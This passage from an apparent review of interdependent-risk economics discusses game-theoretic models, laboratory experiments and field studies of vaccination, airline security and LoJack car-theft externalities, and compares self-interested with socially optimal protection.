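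The transfer risks also look too high compared with p. In equilibrium, only airlines without screening pass on bombs, and each of them must receive at least 0.1 bombs on average from the others. These airlines must therefore pass on an average of at least 0.1 bombs each, ten times the risk that their bags pose to their own planes. This would make sense only if most bags changed airlines, or if the bags that did were unusually dangerous.

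If an airline's risk from all the others together were instead 0.002, a fifth of its direct risk, its decision would depend on what they did only if r was between 0.00998 and 0.01. The simulation uses real data on which airlines exchange passengers, so it is a useful guide to which airlines could tip the others, but it is weak evidence that airlines need tipping at all.

### Smallpox vaccination before an attack

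In 2003 the US government planned to vaccinate its armed forces against smallpox, in case terrorists released the virus, and to offer the vaccine to up to 10 million emergency workers. It was also considering offering it to the public. Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, calculated how many people would accept the vaccine if everyone cared only about their own survival.

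In their model, people can get vaccinated now, with a one-in-a-million chance of dying from the vaccine, or wait. If an attack comes, those who waited get vaccinated then, unless they have already caught smallpox. Smallpox kills 30% of those infected. For the main estimate, they assume a 1% chance of an attack that exposes 5,000 people, and an R0 of 5. Mass vaccination starts 14 days after the attack and reaches a tenth of the population per day.

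Waiting is as safe as getting vaccinated now if someone who waits has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of catching smallpox after an attack. Multiplying this by the 1% chance of an attack and the 30% death rate gives one in a million, the same as the risk of dying from the vaccine. Voluntary coverage settles at 19%, the level that produces this risk. Total deaths are lowest at 47% coverage.

Bauch and colleagues found that expected deaths are 54% higher with voluntary vaccination. Their figures also show when those deaths would occur.

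| Deaths per million people | Voluntary, 19% coverage | Optimum, 47% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| From vaccination in advance | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Further deaths if there is an attack | 81 | 18 |
| Expected total with a 1% chance of attack | 1 | 0.65 |

If the attack happens, more than four times as many people die in its aftermath under the voluntary policy as under the "optimal" one. But it is 99 times as likely that there is no attack, and then the "optimal" policy only adds deaths from the vaccine, because more people take it.

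To test how much the results depend on the model's inputs, Bauch and colleagues ran it 100,000 times with values drawn at random from ranges they considered realistic. Voluntary coverage averaged 48% and optimal coverage 65%, with 22% more deaths under the voluntary policy. Voluntary coverage never exceeded the optimum, though both varied widely.

The averages depend on the ranges, and the range for the chance of an attack, from 0.1% to 5%, has no source. Raising the chance from 1% to 4.7% raises voluntary coverage from 19% to 60%. If the chance is low enough, nobody should get vaccinated in advance, and the gap disappears.

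In polls, about 60% of Americans said they would choose to get the vaccine. Bauch and colleagues suggest that the public may have overestimated the chance of an attack or how fast smallpox would spread. But they had no data on how likely people thought an attack was. The model can reproduce the polls if this probability is set to a suitable value, so the match doesn't support its assumption that people act out of self-interest. Bauch and colleagues proposed asking people about the risk directly.

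### Influenza vaccination by age

For ordinary influenza, Galvani, Reluga and Chapman used a survey of how people perceived the disease and the vaccine. The title of their 2007 paper describes American policy as "in accord with individual self-interest but not with the utilitarian optimum". The policy gave priority to older people, who are most likely to die of influenza, although children do more to spread it.

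Shim, Meyers and Galvani (2011), in *Optimal H1N1 vaccination strategies based on self-interest versus group interest*, applied the same comparison to the 2009 influenza pandemic. They divided the US population into five age groups and took contact rates from a survey of daily contacts. R0 was 1.4. Without a vaccine, the model predicts that 41% of people would catch the virus, many without symptoms, and that 271 per 100,000 would go to hospital and 13 per 100,000 would die.

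The vaccine was free, but getting it cost each person about $22, mostly in time and travel. The gap between self-interested and optimal coverage depended on when the vaccine became available. If that was three weeks before the pandemic peaked, coverage would be 76% with self-interested decisions and 82% at the optimum. The difference in coverage would barely affect serious illness. Per 100,000 people, there would be 92 hospital admissions instead of 89, and about four deaths in either case.

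If the vaccine arrived three weeks after the peak, people acting in their own interest would reach 37% coverage, while optimal coverage would be 73%. Who gets vaccinated would also differ.

| Age | Self-interested coverage | Optimal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0% | 43% |
| 5 to 24 | 23% | 83% |
| 25 to 49 | 88% | 88% |
| 50 to 64 | 0% | 90% |

In the model, 88% of adults aged 25 to 49 choose to get vaccinated. That is probably close to everyone in the group who might still benefit, because people who have had symptoms know they are immune and don't get vaccinated. The shortfall comes from the other groups, where avoiding the remaining risk is no longer worth $22 to most people.

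Self-interested decisions about the late vaccine would result in 229 hospital admissions and 11 deaths per 100,000, so vaccination would prevent only 42 admissions and two deaths. An optimal programme starting at the peak would prevent 112 admissions and six deaths, and one starting three weeks later would presumably prevent fewer. The gap in coverage is six times as large as before the peak, but closing it would prevent at most about 70 more admissions and four more deaths per 100,000. Delivering the vaccine earlier would do more good than persuading everyone to take it late.

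Small changes in the inputs can switch a whole age group from refusing vaccination to accepting it. If R0 is 1.6 instead of 1.4, everyone aged 25 to 64 gets vaccinated out of self-interest even after the peak, including the 50-to-64 group, which refuses when R0 is 1.4. Shim and colleagues also found that this group responded most strongly to a higher vaccine price.

The results also depend on the value assigned to a life, about $1.05 million based on expected future earnings. At that value, deaths make up roughly 70% of the average person's expected loss without a vaccine, so doubling the value of a life would raise the benefit of vaccination by about 70%. The model also assumes that people know these risks and weigh them correctly. *Can Influenza Epidemics Be Prevented by Voluntary Vaccination?* makes the less demanding assumption that people learn by trial and error from year to year, but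 it still assumes they act only in their own interest.

### Measuring altruism

Shim later led a survey that tested whether people act only in their own interest. According to Yale Scientific, the researchers asked 427 university employees how much they worried about catching influenza and about giving it to others, with and without the vaccine. In the model they fitted to the answers, self-interest accounted for 75% of the motivation to get vaccinated and altruism for 25%.

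The figures are weights in a model of the average employee, so they don't mean that a quarter of people get vaccinated for the sake of others. University employees may not be typical, and reported worry may be a poor measure of what people would give up to protect someone else.

Even if the weight is right, its effect on coverage depends on the model. In Bauch and Earn's model, each vaccination below the herd-immunity threshold prevents one infection. People who counted others' losses at a quarter of their own would therefore keep getting vaccinated up to the threshold whenever r, the harm from vaccination relative to the harm from infection, was below 0.25. At r = 0.2, free-riding would disappear.

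In Amann and Alyousuf's model, the same weight leads to far too much vaccination. With the numbers from the earlier example, coverage is 86% instead of the optimal 63%, and the total cost is 14% above its minimum. A survey can therefore show that people are altruistic without showing whether voluntary coverage will be too low or too high.

People must also realise that their vaccination helps others. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* fitted several game models to a telephone survey of 1,015 parents about a campaign that began in August 2013. The best-fitting model included a wish to protect others, but only some parents understood that the campaign was meant to do this. Infections in the outbreak caused no symptoms, so parents also could not see whether enough children had been vaccinated to stop it.

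### Self-interested and Kantian parents

In *A game-theoretic analysis of childhood vaccination behavior*, De Donder, Llavador and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that parents are self-interested against the alternative that they are "Kantian", after Immanuel Kant's principle of acting as you would want everyone to act. A self-interested parent asks whether to change only their own decision, while a Kantian parent asks whether it would be better if all parents changed theirs in the same proportion.

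Kantian parents vaccinate more than self-interested parents because they imagine everyone else making the same choice, which would also protect their own child. They needn't care about anyone else's children to do this. In Bauch and Earn's model with R0 = 5 and r = 0.2, self-interested parents reach 75% coverage, while identical Kantian parents would choose the optimum of 80%.

De Donder and colleagues surveyed adults about measles vaccination in the US, the UK, Germany, France, Canada and Mexico, with between 1,052 and 1,210 respondents in each country. They asked how likely and how bad the vaccine's side effects were, and how likely a child with measles was to die. For each model, they calculated how often parents would have to do the opposite of what it prescribed to produce the decisions they reported. The Kantian model required fewer such reversals in all six countries.

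The parents' beliefs make vaccination look like a bad choice for many purely self-interested people. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad side effect at 2% to 5%, though they didn't think it would be very severe. De Donder and colleagues give the actual chance of aseptic meningitis, the most severe side effect, as one in 10 million.

An unvaccinated American child had only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching measles before the age of five, and the median American respondent thought measles killed 0.3% of those who caught it. With these numbers, a parent would refuse the vaccine if they saw even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a side effect that took away 15% of a child's health.

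The model does not predict mass refusal because it gives parents a random, almost always positive bonus for vaccinating. The bonus represents the satisfaction of following doctors' advice and doing what the neighbours do. Even the "self-interested" parents in the comparison therefore respond to social norms. The size of the bonus affects how many of them vaccinate, and De Donder and colleagues repeated the comparison with several sizes.

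Another assumption may put the self-interested model at a disadvantage. Each parent keeps their own estimate of the vaccine's risk, but all parents in a country get the same median estimate of how deadly measles is. A parent who greatly overestimates both dangers is therefore treated as greatly overestimating only the vaccine's.

The result is probably better evidence against pure self-interest than for Kantian reasoning. In the US, Germany, France and Mexico, both models predicted lower coverage than parents reported, and the Kantian model came closer because it always predicts more vaccination. Almost any other reason to vaccinate would also have improved the fit. De Donder and colleagues think a social norm is the likely cause, not Kantian calculation. Official rules may also play a part, since all 50 American states require measles vaccination for public school, although parents can often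 get an exemption.

In a second survey, Americans and French people said how they would react if herd immunity against a childhood disease were already well established.

| Effect on vaccinating their own child | US | France |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages it | 68% | 57% |
| Makes no difference | 25% | 35% |
| Discourages it | 6% | 7% |

Among people who had refused the vaccine or would refuse it, 31% in the US and 24% in France said that high coverage keeping their child safe was a very important reason for refusing. Possible side effects were very important to 56% and 62%, respectively. Romley, Goutam and Sood (2016), in *National Survey Indicates that Individual Vaccination Decisions Respond Positively to Community Vaccination*, found that people were more willing to get vaccinated when more of their community had done so, whereas a free-rider would be less willing.

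The respondents were answering about imagined situations, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they would rely on others. But if high coverage encourages vaccination, people's choices are complements, even though the vaccine's medical benefits alone would make them substitutes. Models based on self-interest would then underestimate coverage where vaccination is already the norm. They could also fail to predict that coverage will stay low in a community where few people vaccinate, because people there also tend to follow others.

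## Laboratory experiments and questionnaires

In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs, so they can calculate the equilibrium and the social optimum in advance. They then observe what participants do when their own money depends on the result.

### Certain and uncertain losses

In *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) had 520 people, mostly students, play a security game in pairs. Protection cost 12 points. In a version with certain losses, each player lost 10 points if only one of them went without protection, and 16 if both did.

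| | Your cost if the other invests | Your cost if the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| You invest | 12 | 22 |
| You do not invest | 10 | 16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player pays 16 in equilibrium but would pay 12 if both invested. Pairs played ten rounds and knew when the game would end. In theory, repetition doesn't change the equilibrium, because nobody has a reason to invest in the last round, so nobody can gain by building trust in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

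In the other versions, an unprotected player had a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of causing a loss to both players. The researchers made the loss smaller when it was more likely, so that the expected costs stayed about the same.

| Version | Loss | Share of choices to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Certain losses | 10 or 16 | 57% |
| 60% chance | 19 | 41% |
| 40% chance | 25 | 31% |
| 20% chance | 50 | 26% |

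People did better than the equilibrium prediction, which is zero investment in every row. But costs improved less than the 57% investment rate suggests. When losses are certain, a pair's total cost is 32 whether one player invests or neither does, and it falls only when both invest. If partners' choices were unrelated, both would invest in about a third of rounds, and they can't both have invested in more than 57%.

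Players seem to have reciprocated less when losses were uncertain. With certain losses, the odds that a player would invest were about 3.9 times as high if the partner had invested in the previous round. With uncertain losses, they were only 2.4 times as high, even when players could see each other's choices. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that refusing to invest is a poor punishment if it may not harm the other player. Players who had gone without protection were also more likely to invest after suffering a loss than after avoiding one.

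In the uncertain versions, people invested less when they faced a 20% chance of losing 50 than when they faced a 60% chance of losing 19, probably because they suffered losses less often. Caution can't explain the differences between these versions, because a 20% chance of losing 50 is the bigger gamble and cautious people should have invested more to avoid it.

In some sessions, players learned only whether they had suffered a loss, not what their partner had chosen. Investment was 35% in these sessions, compared with 31% when players could see everything, although the researchers had expected the limited information to reduce it.

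### Groups that decide together

Airlines and firms usually make decisions in groups. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared individuals with groups of three who discussed each choice and shared the result equally. They used Kunreuther and Heal's two-player game with p = 0.4, q = 0.2, L = 100 and C = 45. Each side pays 45 if both invest and expects to lose 52 if neither does. In equilibrium, players who care only about expected cost don't invest. A second version replaced the uncertain losses with certain losses equal to their expected values.

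| | Individuals who invested | Groups that invested |
|---|---|---|
| Certain losses | 78% | 32% |
| Uncertain losses | 22% | 52% |

Uncertainty made individuals much less cooperative and groups more cooperative. The study had 202 participants, but each group counted as one player, so the version in which losses were certain had only 16 groups and 22 individuals. The exact percentages are therefore imprecise, although the reversal is large.

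The recorded discussions suggest why it happened. With certain losses, half the groups had a member who worked out that not investing always paid better and easily convinced the others. With uncertain losses, only 17% of groups had a member who worked this out. Of the 30 groups recorded in that version, 11 at least once turned down a proposal to stop investing, most often because someone thought stopping was too risky.

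The groups may therefore not have been unselfish. The prediction that nobody invests assumes that players are risk-neutral. A group that would rather pay 45 than face a 40% chance of losing 100 will want to invest if it expects the other group to. For two such groups, investing together is an equilibrium, so the game is a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther (2013), in *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?*, later found that group members worry more about risk because they want to avoid guilt and blame if things go wrong.

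### Coordination games

People mostly fail to reach full protection even when it is an equilibrium for risk-neutral players. In *Interdependent security experiments*, Shafran (2010) put students in groups of seven and gave each student 30 cents per round, of which they could lose 24. Investing 4 cents reduced the investor's chance of a loss and, to a lesser extent, everyone else's. The expected cost per student was 9.6 cents if nobody invested and 5.9 cents if everybody did. Both outcomes were equilibria, so the price of anarchy was about 1.6.

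Participants chose to invest about 37% of the time. Most groups stayed between the two equilibria and showed no sign of settling on either. Across all versions of the game, everyone in a group made the same choice in only about 3% of rounds. If seven people each invested at random 37% of the time, they would all make the same choice in about 4% of rounds.

Investing was unattractive because, at full price, it was worthwhile only if at least five of the other six players invested too. Shafran also tested two subsidies, one that halved the price for everyone and one that in effect gave two of the seven players free protection. The middle column of the next table, calculated from his payoffs, shows how likely each other player must be to invest before investing is worthwhile.

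| Version | Confidence needed in each other player | Share of choices to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 81% | 37% |
| Two players protected free | 72% | 43%, among the other five |
| Half price | 35% | 63% |

People invested more when they needed less confidence in others. But at half price, more than a third of choices were not to invest, even though everyone should have, given how many others did.

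The free protection for two players was meant to tip the rest into investing, but it had only a small effect, which might have been due to chance. This was a weak test of tipping, because two players weren't a critical coalition in this game. Each of the other five still needed three of the remaining four to invest for investing to be worthwhile. The two policies protected about the same number of players per dollar of subsidy.

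Shafran's players also reacted to luck more than to each other. Unprotected players who suffered a loss were about 9 percentage points more likely to invest in the next round. Players were not detectably more likely to invest when investing would have been the best response to the others' last choices. When Shafran switched to a game with the same expected payoffs but no price for the safer choice, groups came closer to an equilibrium, and they moved away again when the original game resumed. Part of the failure therefore came from the difficulty of weighing a sure cost against a risk.

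Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, also found that coordination failure was widespread when everyone decided at the same time. Players did better when they could choose who went first, as the theory predicts for the two airlines. Coordination was also more common when a player's own investment could prevent the largest single threat to that player, presumably because the benefit of investing then depends less on what others do.

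### Paying for a vaccine

Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, turned Bauch and Earn's model into a game for groups of eight. They recruited 384 students to play four versions of the game, and each student played 20 rounds, with a new group every time. Vaccination gave full protection and cost 5 points. An unvaccinated player's chance of infection followed Bauch and Earn's formula and fell to zero once four people in the group were vaccinated if R0 was 2, or six if R0 was 4.

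In the version with the smallest loss, nobody should get vaccinated. An infected player loses 8 points, and the chance of infection is at most 50%, so the vaccine prevents an expected loss of at most 4 points. The other three versions have pure equilibria in which exactly four or six people get vaccinated, and these are also optimal. But strangers who can't talk cannot agree on who those people should be, so Lim and Zhang compared behaviour with the equilibrium in which everyone randomises.

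| R0 | Loss from infection | Vaccinated in equilibrium | Vaccinated in the experiment | Vaccinated at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 2 | 40 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 6 |

More people got vaccinated when the disease was worse or more infectious, as the theory predicts. In the last row, the average number vaccinated was also very close to the optimum. The groups did less well on cost. The next table gives each group's expected total cost, assuming that each person got vaccinated independently at the observed rate. That assumption closely reproduces how often the groups reached herd immunity.

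| R0 | Loss from infection | Cost in equilibrium | Cost in the experiment | Cost at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | About 26 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | About 37 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 40 | About 45 | 30 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | About 70 | 30 |

When infection cost 80, a third of the groups had too few people vaccinated, and each missing vaccination led to one infection. Other groups had more than six people vaccinated, but the extra vaccinations saved them nothing. In equilibrium, players would have allowed for the risk of a shortfall by getting vaccinated more often, with about seven out of eight protected. Individual self-interest would then produce too much vaccination, the opposite of Bauch and Earn's result for a large population.

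Lim and Zhang conclude that a mandate isn't necessary to reach the social optimum if the vaccine is beneficial enough. Their data don't support this very well, because the vaccine was most beneficial in the last version, where voluntary choices cost the groups more than twice as much as the optimum.

Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, ran a similar game with 269 students in groups of eight to ten that stayed together for 24 rounds. The vaccine cost 20 or 60 points. When infected, "young" players lost 100 points and "elderly" players lost 150 or 400. The vaccine halved both the chance of infection and the points lost to it. In low-risk rounds, the disease almost died out once 20% of the group was vaccinated, while in high-risk rounds this took 70%.

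The study doesn't compare behaviour with an equilibrium, but the payoffs imply one. The next table gives the pure equilibria for a group of ten, and the optimum if half the players are elderly.

| Risk | Vaccinated in equilibrium | Vaccinated at the optimum | Vaccinated in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% to 30% | 20% to 40% | 40% |
| High | 70% to 80% | 70% to 90% | 67% |

People therefore vaccinated somewhat more than self-interest required when the risk was low, and slightly less when it was high. They also free-rode, as theory predicts when one person's vaccination substitutes for another's. All else equal, a player was 19 percentage points less likely to get vaccinated if everyone else had done so in the previous round than if nobody had. This response is much weaker than the payoffs would justify, since the vaccine is worthless to someone whose whole group is already protected.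 Each past infection raised the probability of getting vaccinated by about 7 percentage points.

### When people care about the group

If people fall short of the optimum because they count only their own costs, paying them for the group's result should help. Chapman and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Using Game Theory to Examine Incentives in Influenza Vaccination Behavior*, with players labelled young or elderly. According to Rutgers University, 287 students took part, each starting with 4,000 points. Young players did more to spread the disease, while elderly players suffered more from it. The group would do best if all the young players and none of the elderly got vaccinated.

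When the researchers paid players for their own points, more elderly than young players got vaccinated, in line with the equilibrium. When they paid players for the group's points, more young than elderly players did, and total scores rose. The young players evidently understood that their vaccination would help the others, but many declined it when they were paid for their own points. Even among players paid for the group's points, some did not choose what was best for the group. Gretchen Chapman, who led the study, described the behaviour as much less extreme than the theory predicted.

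Some people protect others without any such payment. Böhm, Betsch and Korn (2016), in *Selfish-rational non-vaccination*, introduced the I-Vax game, in which both the disease and the vaccine carry a risk. They found that players responded strategically to each other's choices, but psychological factors also mattered. The review *Digital Gamification to Enhance Vaccine Knowledge and Uptake* reports that in an I-Vax experiment, players with prosocial preferences got vaccinated more often than selfish ones. Players who already had a positive attitude to vaccination also got vaccinated more often and were less likely to change their behaviour during the game. These results show that β, the weight people give to others' costs, is above zero for some players, but they don't show whether it is large enough to make Chen and colleagues' limit of 1/β reassuring.

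The weight also seems to depend on who benefits. In *The willingness to vaccinate increases when vaccination protects others*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues ran a version of I-Vax with 297 players and varied why some people were unvaccinated. Players' odds of getting vaccinated were 2.4 times as high when those people weren't to blame for being unvaccinated as when they had been unwilling. The theory leaves this out because it uses a single value of β for everyone.

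### What people say they would do

Hershey, Asch and colleagues (1994), in *The Roles of Altruism, Free Riding, and Bandwagoning in Vaccination Decisions*, used a questionnaire to separate three motives that can be hard to tell apart in a game. They asked 472 people whether they would accept a vaccine in six imagined situations. A free rider becomes less willing when many others are vaccinated, someone who follows the crowd becomes more willing, and an altruist accepts some personal risk if it protects many people.

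Following the crowd, altruism and free-riding all influenced the answers. According to the National Academies, following the crowd was much more common than the other two. Wording that drew attention to the chance to free-ride increased free-riding, but wording that stressed altruism didn't increase altruism. Hershey and colleagues suggest that health campaigns should publicise high vaccination rates.

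That advice looks risky because people in Ibuka and colleagues' game became less willing to get vaccinated when they saw high coverage. But the two studies measured different things. People answering the questionnaire could follow the crowd without giving anything up. Players in the game paid for their choices and had an exact table of infection risks, and they could learn nothing more about the vaccine's safety from other players' behaviour. Outside the laboratory, people may reasonably treat a neighbour's vaccination as evidence that the vaccine is safe.

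If people often follow the crowd in real decisions, free-riding may not leave vaccination coverage below the social optimum, as is usually concluded. *Conforming and Non-conforming Peer Effects in Vaccination Decisions* (Bodine-Baron, Nowak and colleagues, 2013) models people who want to free-ride but also to do what others do. In the model, coverage can settle above or below the social optimum, and even a small subsidy can sometimes eradicate the disease.

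### Coordination games and free-rider games compared

Across all these games, usually between a fifth and four-fifths of people chose protection, while the predictions ranged from nobody to everybody. People responded to incentives in the expected direction, but less strongly than the theory predicts. This weaker response helps a group when the equilibrium is no protection, as in the prisoner's dilemmas and with the mildest disease in Lim and Zhang's study, but hurts it when a few missing vaccinations cause large losses.

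Some protection is therefore weak evidence of altruism when the equilibrium is zero. In any game, some players misunderstand the rules, and here their mistakes can only raise the average. Better evidence comes from what changes players' behaviour, such as a partner's last choice or the reason other people are unvaccinated.

The two kinds of game seem to differ in how much partial protection achieves. In Lim and Zhang's mildest version, only 24% of choices were to vaccinate, but this closed almost half the gap between the equilibrium cost and the optimum. As in Bauch and Earn's model, each vaccination up to the threshold prevented one infection. In Shafran's coordination game, 37% of choices were to invest, but this closed only about a tenth of the gap between the bad equilibrium and the good one, because with complements, protection does much less good until most others have it too.

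In theory, coordination games are also easier to fix, and Hess and colleagues' result with players who moved in sequence supports this. But none of these experiments compares the two kinds of game with everything else held equal. The experiments differed in group size, prices and how often players met the same people, so the comparison is tentative.

### Stakes, repetition, feedback and framing

The stakes were tiny. In Kunreuther and colleagues' version in which losses were certain, a player could save 20 to 60 cents a round by not investing, but only if the researchers drew that pair and that game for payment. Given the odds of being drawn, the saving was worth at most about 2.5 cents in a typical session of eight games. Shafran's players could gain or lose no more than a few cents per round by changing their choice. People may be more generous, or more careless, when so little money is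 at stake.

Probabilities are a more serious problem, because losses in these games were common. Players had many chances to learn from losses and invested more after suffering one. A real airline with a one-in-a-million risk would almost never have a loss to learn from. Kunreuther and colleagues found the least investment when losses were rarest and largest, which suggests that real protection against rare disasters could be lower still. They propose experiments with probabilities below 10% and very high losses.

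Repeating a game can raise or lower protection. Partners who meet ten times can reward each other, which most parents deciding about a vaccine can't do. But among Kunreuther and colleagues' experienced players, investment with certain losses fell sharply in the last two rounds, when there was little future cooperation left to protect. In Ibuka and colleagues' game, vaccination started at 67% and fell by 14 points over the next two rounds. A one-off decision may look more like the first round than the average across rounds.

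How a game is described to players also matters. Lim and Zhang's players bought a "shield" against turning red, while Ibuka and colleagues told theirs that the disease was influenza. A medical story may bring in attitudes unrelated to the payoffs, but leaving it out removes social norms that affect real decisions. Most of the games also offer only one form of protection. *Vaccination decisions under risk*, an experimental study of COVID-19 prevention, lets people reduce social contact as well as get vaccinated. Someone who stays at home is unvaccinated but not necessarily free-riding, and researchers can't tell the difference in a game where the vaccine is the only choice.

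## Field measurements: car theft, vaccination rates and computer security

Outside the laboratory, researchers can count how many people protect themselves, but they can't learn from the count alone why the others don't. One parent may free-ride, skipping a vaccine because her child is already safe among vaccinated classmates. Another may lower coverage by just as much without free-riding, because she has no clinic nearby, overestimates the side effects or distrusts the health authorities.

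A field study can avoid this problem by measuring the externality. If protecting one more person would save society more than the protection costs, there is too little protection, whatever people's reasons for going without it. A study can also test whether free-riding is the reason by measuring how people react when others protect themselves or when the danger grows.

### A hidden device that protects other people's cars

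LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which the police switch on remotely and track if the car is stolen. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with LoJack and $4,000 without it.

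Thieves can't see which cars have a LoJack device, so installing one doesn't make them any less likely to steal that particular car. If theft falls as more people buy LoJack, the entire drop is an externality. Ayres and Levitt (1998) tried to measure it in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*.

LoJack works only with the cooperation of local police, so the company entered one market at a time, starting with Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides about the study, the data covered 57 cities with populations over 250,000 from 1981 to 1994. Cities with LoJack had 1.8 car thefts a year per 100 residents, compared with 1.2 across all 57. Comparing these rates would make LoJack look harmful, so its effect has to be measured by how theft changed in each city after the device arrived.

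Car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevent one theft a year. Other crimes hardly changed, so a general fall in crime is unlikely to explain the drop. Theft also fell somewhat in the rest of each state, where it would have risen if thieves had simply left the city.

According to the slides, such a rare device may have a large effect because many stolen cars go to "chop shops", which take them apart and sell the pieces. If 3% of cars have LoJack, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one that leads the police to it. Doubling the share to 6% would raise that chance only to 95%, so most of the shop's risk comes from the first few devices.

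### Who benefits from LoJack

If a car has a 3% chance of theft each year, LoJack saves its owner and insurer an expected $90 (3% of $3,000). If it also prevents a third of a theft elsewhere, it saves other people about $1,300, so the owner and insurer receive only about 6% of the total benefit. This rough calculation agrees with Ayres and Levitt's estimate that they receive less than 10%.

They also estimated that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of one more LoJack was as much as 15 times its cost. The owner and insurer together get less than a tenth of this benefit, so to them the device is worth less than 1.5 times its cost, and an insured owner gets only part of that. Some insurers offer a discount for LoJack, but NBER describes the discounts as far too small to raise purchases to the optimum. An insurer that covers a tenth of the cars in a city gets only about a tenth of the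 savings when its customers' LoJacks prevent thefts from other people.

About 2% of cars had LoJack five years after it reached a city. The share was low partly because of free-riding and partly because buyers had LoJack fitted in new cars, which replace old ones slowly. Even so, 2% was almost certainly too few, because the benefit was so far above the cost.

The exact ratio is less certain. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, a later study of LoJack in Mexico, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) notes that in Ayres and Levitt's estimates, fitting LoJack to 2% of cars reduces theft by 60%. In a city that loses 3% of its cars a year, each device would then prevent almost one theft, rather than a third of one. Both figures could be right if later devices prevent fewer thefts than the first ones. Even if each device prevented only a tenth of a theft, other people would receive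 about four-fifths of the benefit.

The factor of 15 applies only to the next device, so it isn't a price of anarchy. Calculating the price of anarchy would require knowing how quickly the benefit shrinks as more cars have LoJack and how many devices would be optimal.

### When thieves know which cars to avoid

In 2001 Ford began selling certain new models in Mexico with LoJack installed at no extra charge. The programme eventually covered nine models in four states. Ford's dealers advertised it heavily, so thieves could tell which models had the device even though it was hidden. Buyers paid the same price in every state and couldn't decline the device, so the protected cars weren't simply those with the most worried owners.

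Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for trends in each state. A common alternative, comparing the four states with the others, would make LoJack seem more effective than it was if thieves moved to the other states.

| Cars | Thefts per year before LoJack | Estimated change | 95% margin of error |
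|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in the four states | 247 | −119 | ±4 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 | ±10 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | ±460 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | ±96 |

Thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, but thefts of the same models elsewhere rose by 52%. The increase was largest in the nearest states, at 156%. This makes sense if thieves were supplying a market for parts that fit only those models. The 22 extra thefts offset 18% of the reduction, so most of the reduction was a real fall in crime.

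The 18% does not include the other models. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence that thieves switched to them, but so many of these cars were stolen each year that a large switch would be hard to detect. Across the four states, the margin of error for other models runs from a fall of several hundred thefts to a rise of about 160, and a rise that large would more than cancel the whole benefit. The margin of ±4 for the protected cars is probably too narrow, since only four states had the programme. An alternative method, using distant states for comparison, gave a reduction of 43%, with a range from about 19% to 60%.

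After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the LoJack recovery service, and only 60% did. The reduction in theft was 51% in the first year and 44% in the second. Thieves couldn't tell which of these cars still had the service, so owners who dropped it seem to have kept most of the protection.

When thieves knew which models had LoJack, it pushed some thefts towards unprotected owners, like the visible burglar alarms described earlier. People could therefore buy too much of it, but there is little sign of this in Mexico. Ford ended the programme in 2006, and Gonzalez-Navarro found that it hadn't increased sales of the protected models. The average car in his data had only a 0.7% chance of being stolen each year, so halving that may not have mattered much to buyers.

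### How far influenza vaccination protects others

Most vaccine trials can't measure the externality because they compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same community, where the unvaccinated people benefit too. *Measuring Social and Externality Benefits of Influenza Vaccination* (White, 2019) describes a trial by Loeb and colleagues that avoided this problem by giving the influenza vaccine to children in some isolated Canadian communities and a placebo to children in others. Adults also caught less influenza in the communities where children got the vaccine.

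Deaths from influenza are too rare for a trial of this size to measure the vaccine's effect on them, so White used a natural experiment. Health authorities choose the strains for the American vaccine in February or March, and by winter the virus may have changed. From 1994 to 2016, the share of circulating viruses that matched the vaccine ranged from 11% to 100%. If vaccination saves lives, states with high coverage should have lower death rates than other states in years with a good match, and much of that difference should disappear in years with a bad one. Almost everyone who gets vaccinated does so before anyone knows how good the match is, so the match can't affect their decision.

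White found that raising US coverage by one percentage point would prevent about 14.5 million hours of absence from work and about 795 deaths per year, or one death for about every 4,100 vaccinations. The estimate is large but believable. Influenza kills roughly 20,000 to 40,000 Americans a year, so at this rate preventing all these deaths would take another 25 to 50 percentage points of coverage.

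Vaccinating people under 75 produced nearly all the benefit, even though nearly all the lives saved were those of people aged 75 or over. The vaccine works less well in older people, so they depend heavily on younger people not infecting them. The evidence for this split is weaker than the evidence for the total, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if vaccinating either group had the same effect.

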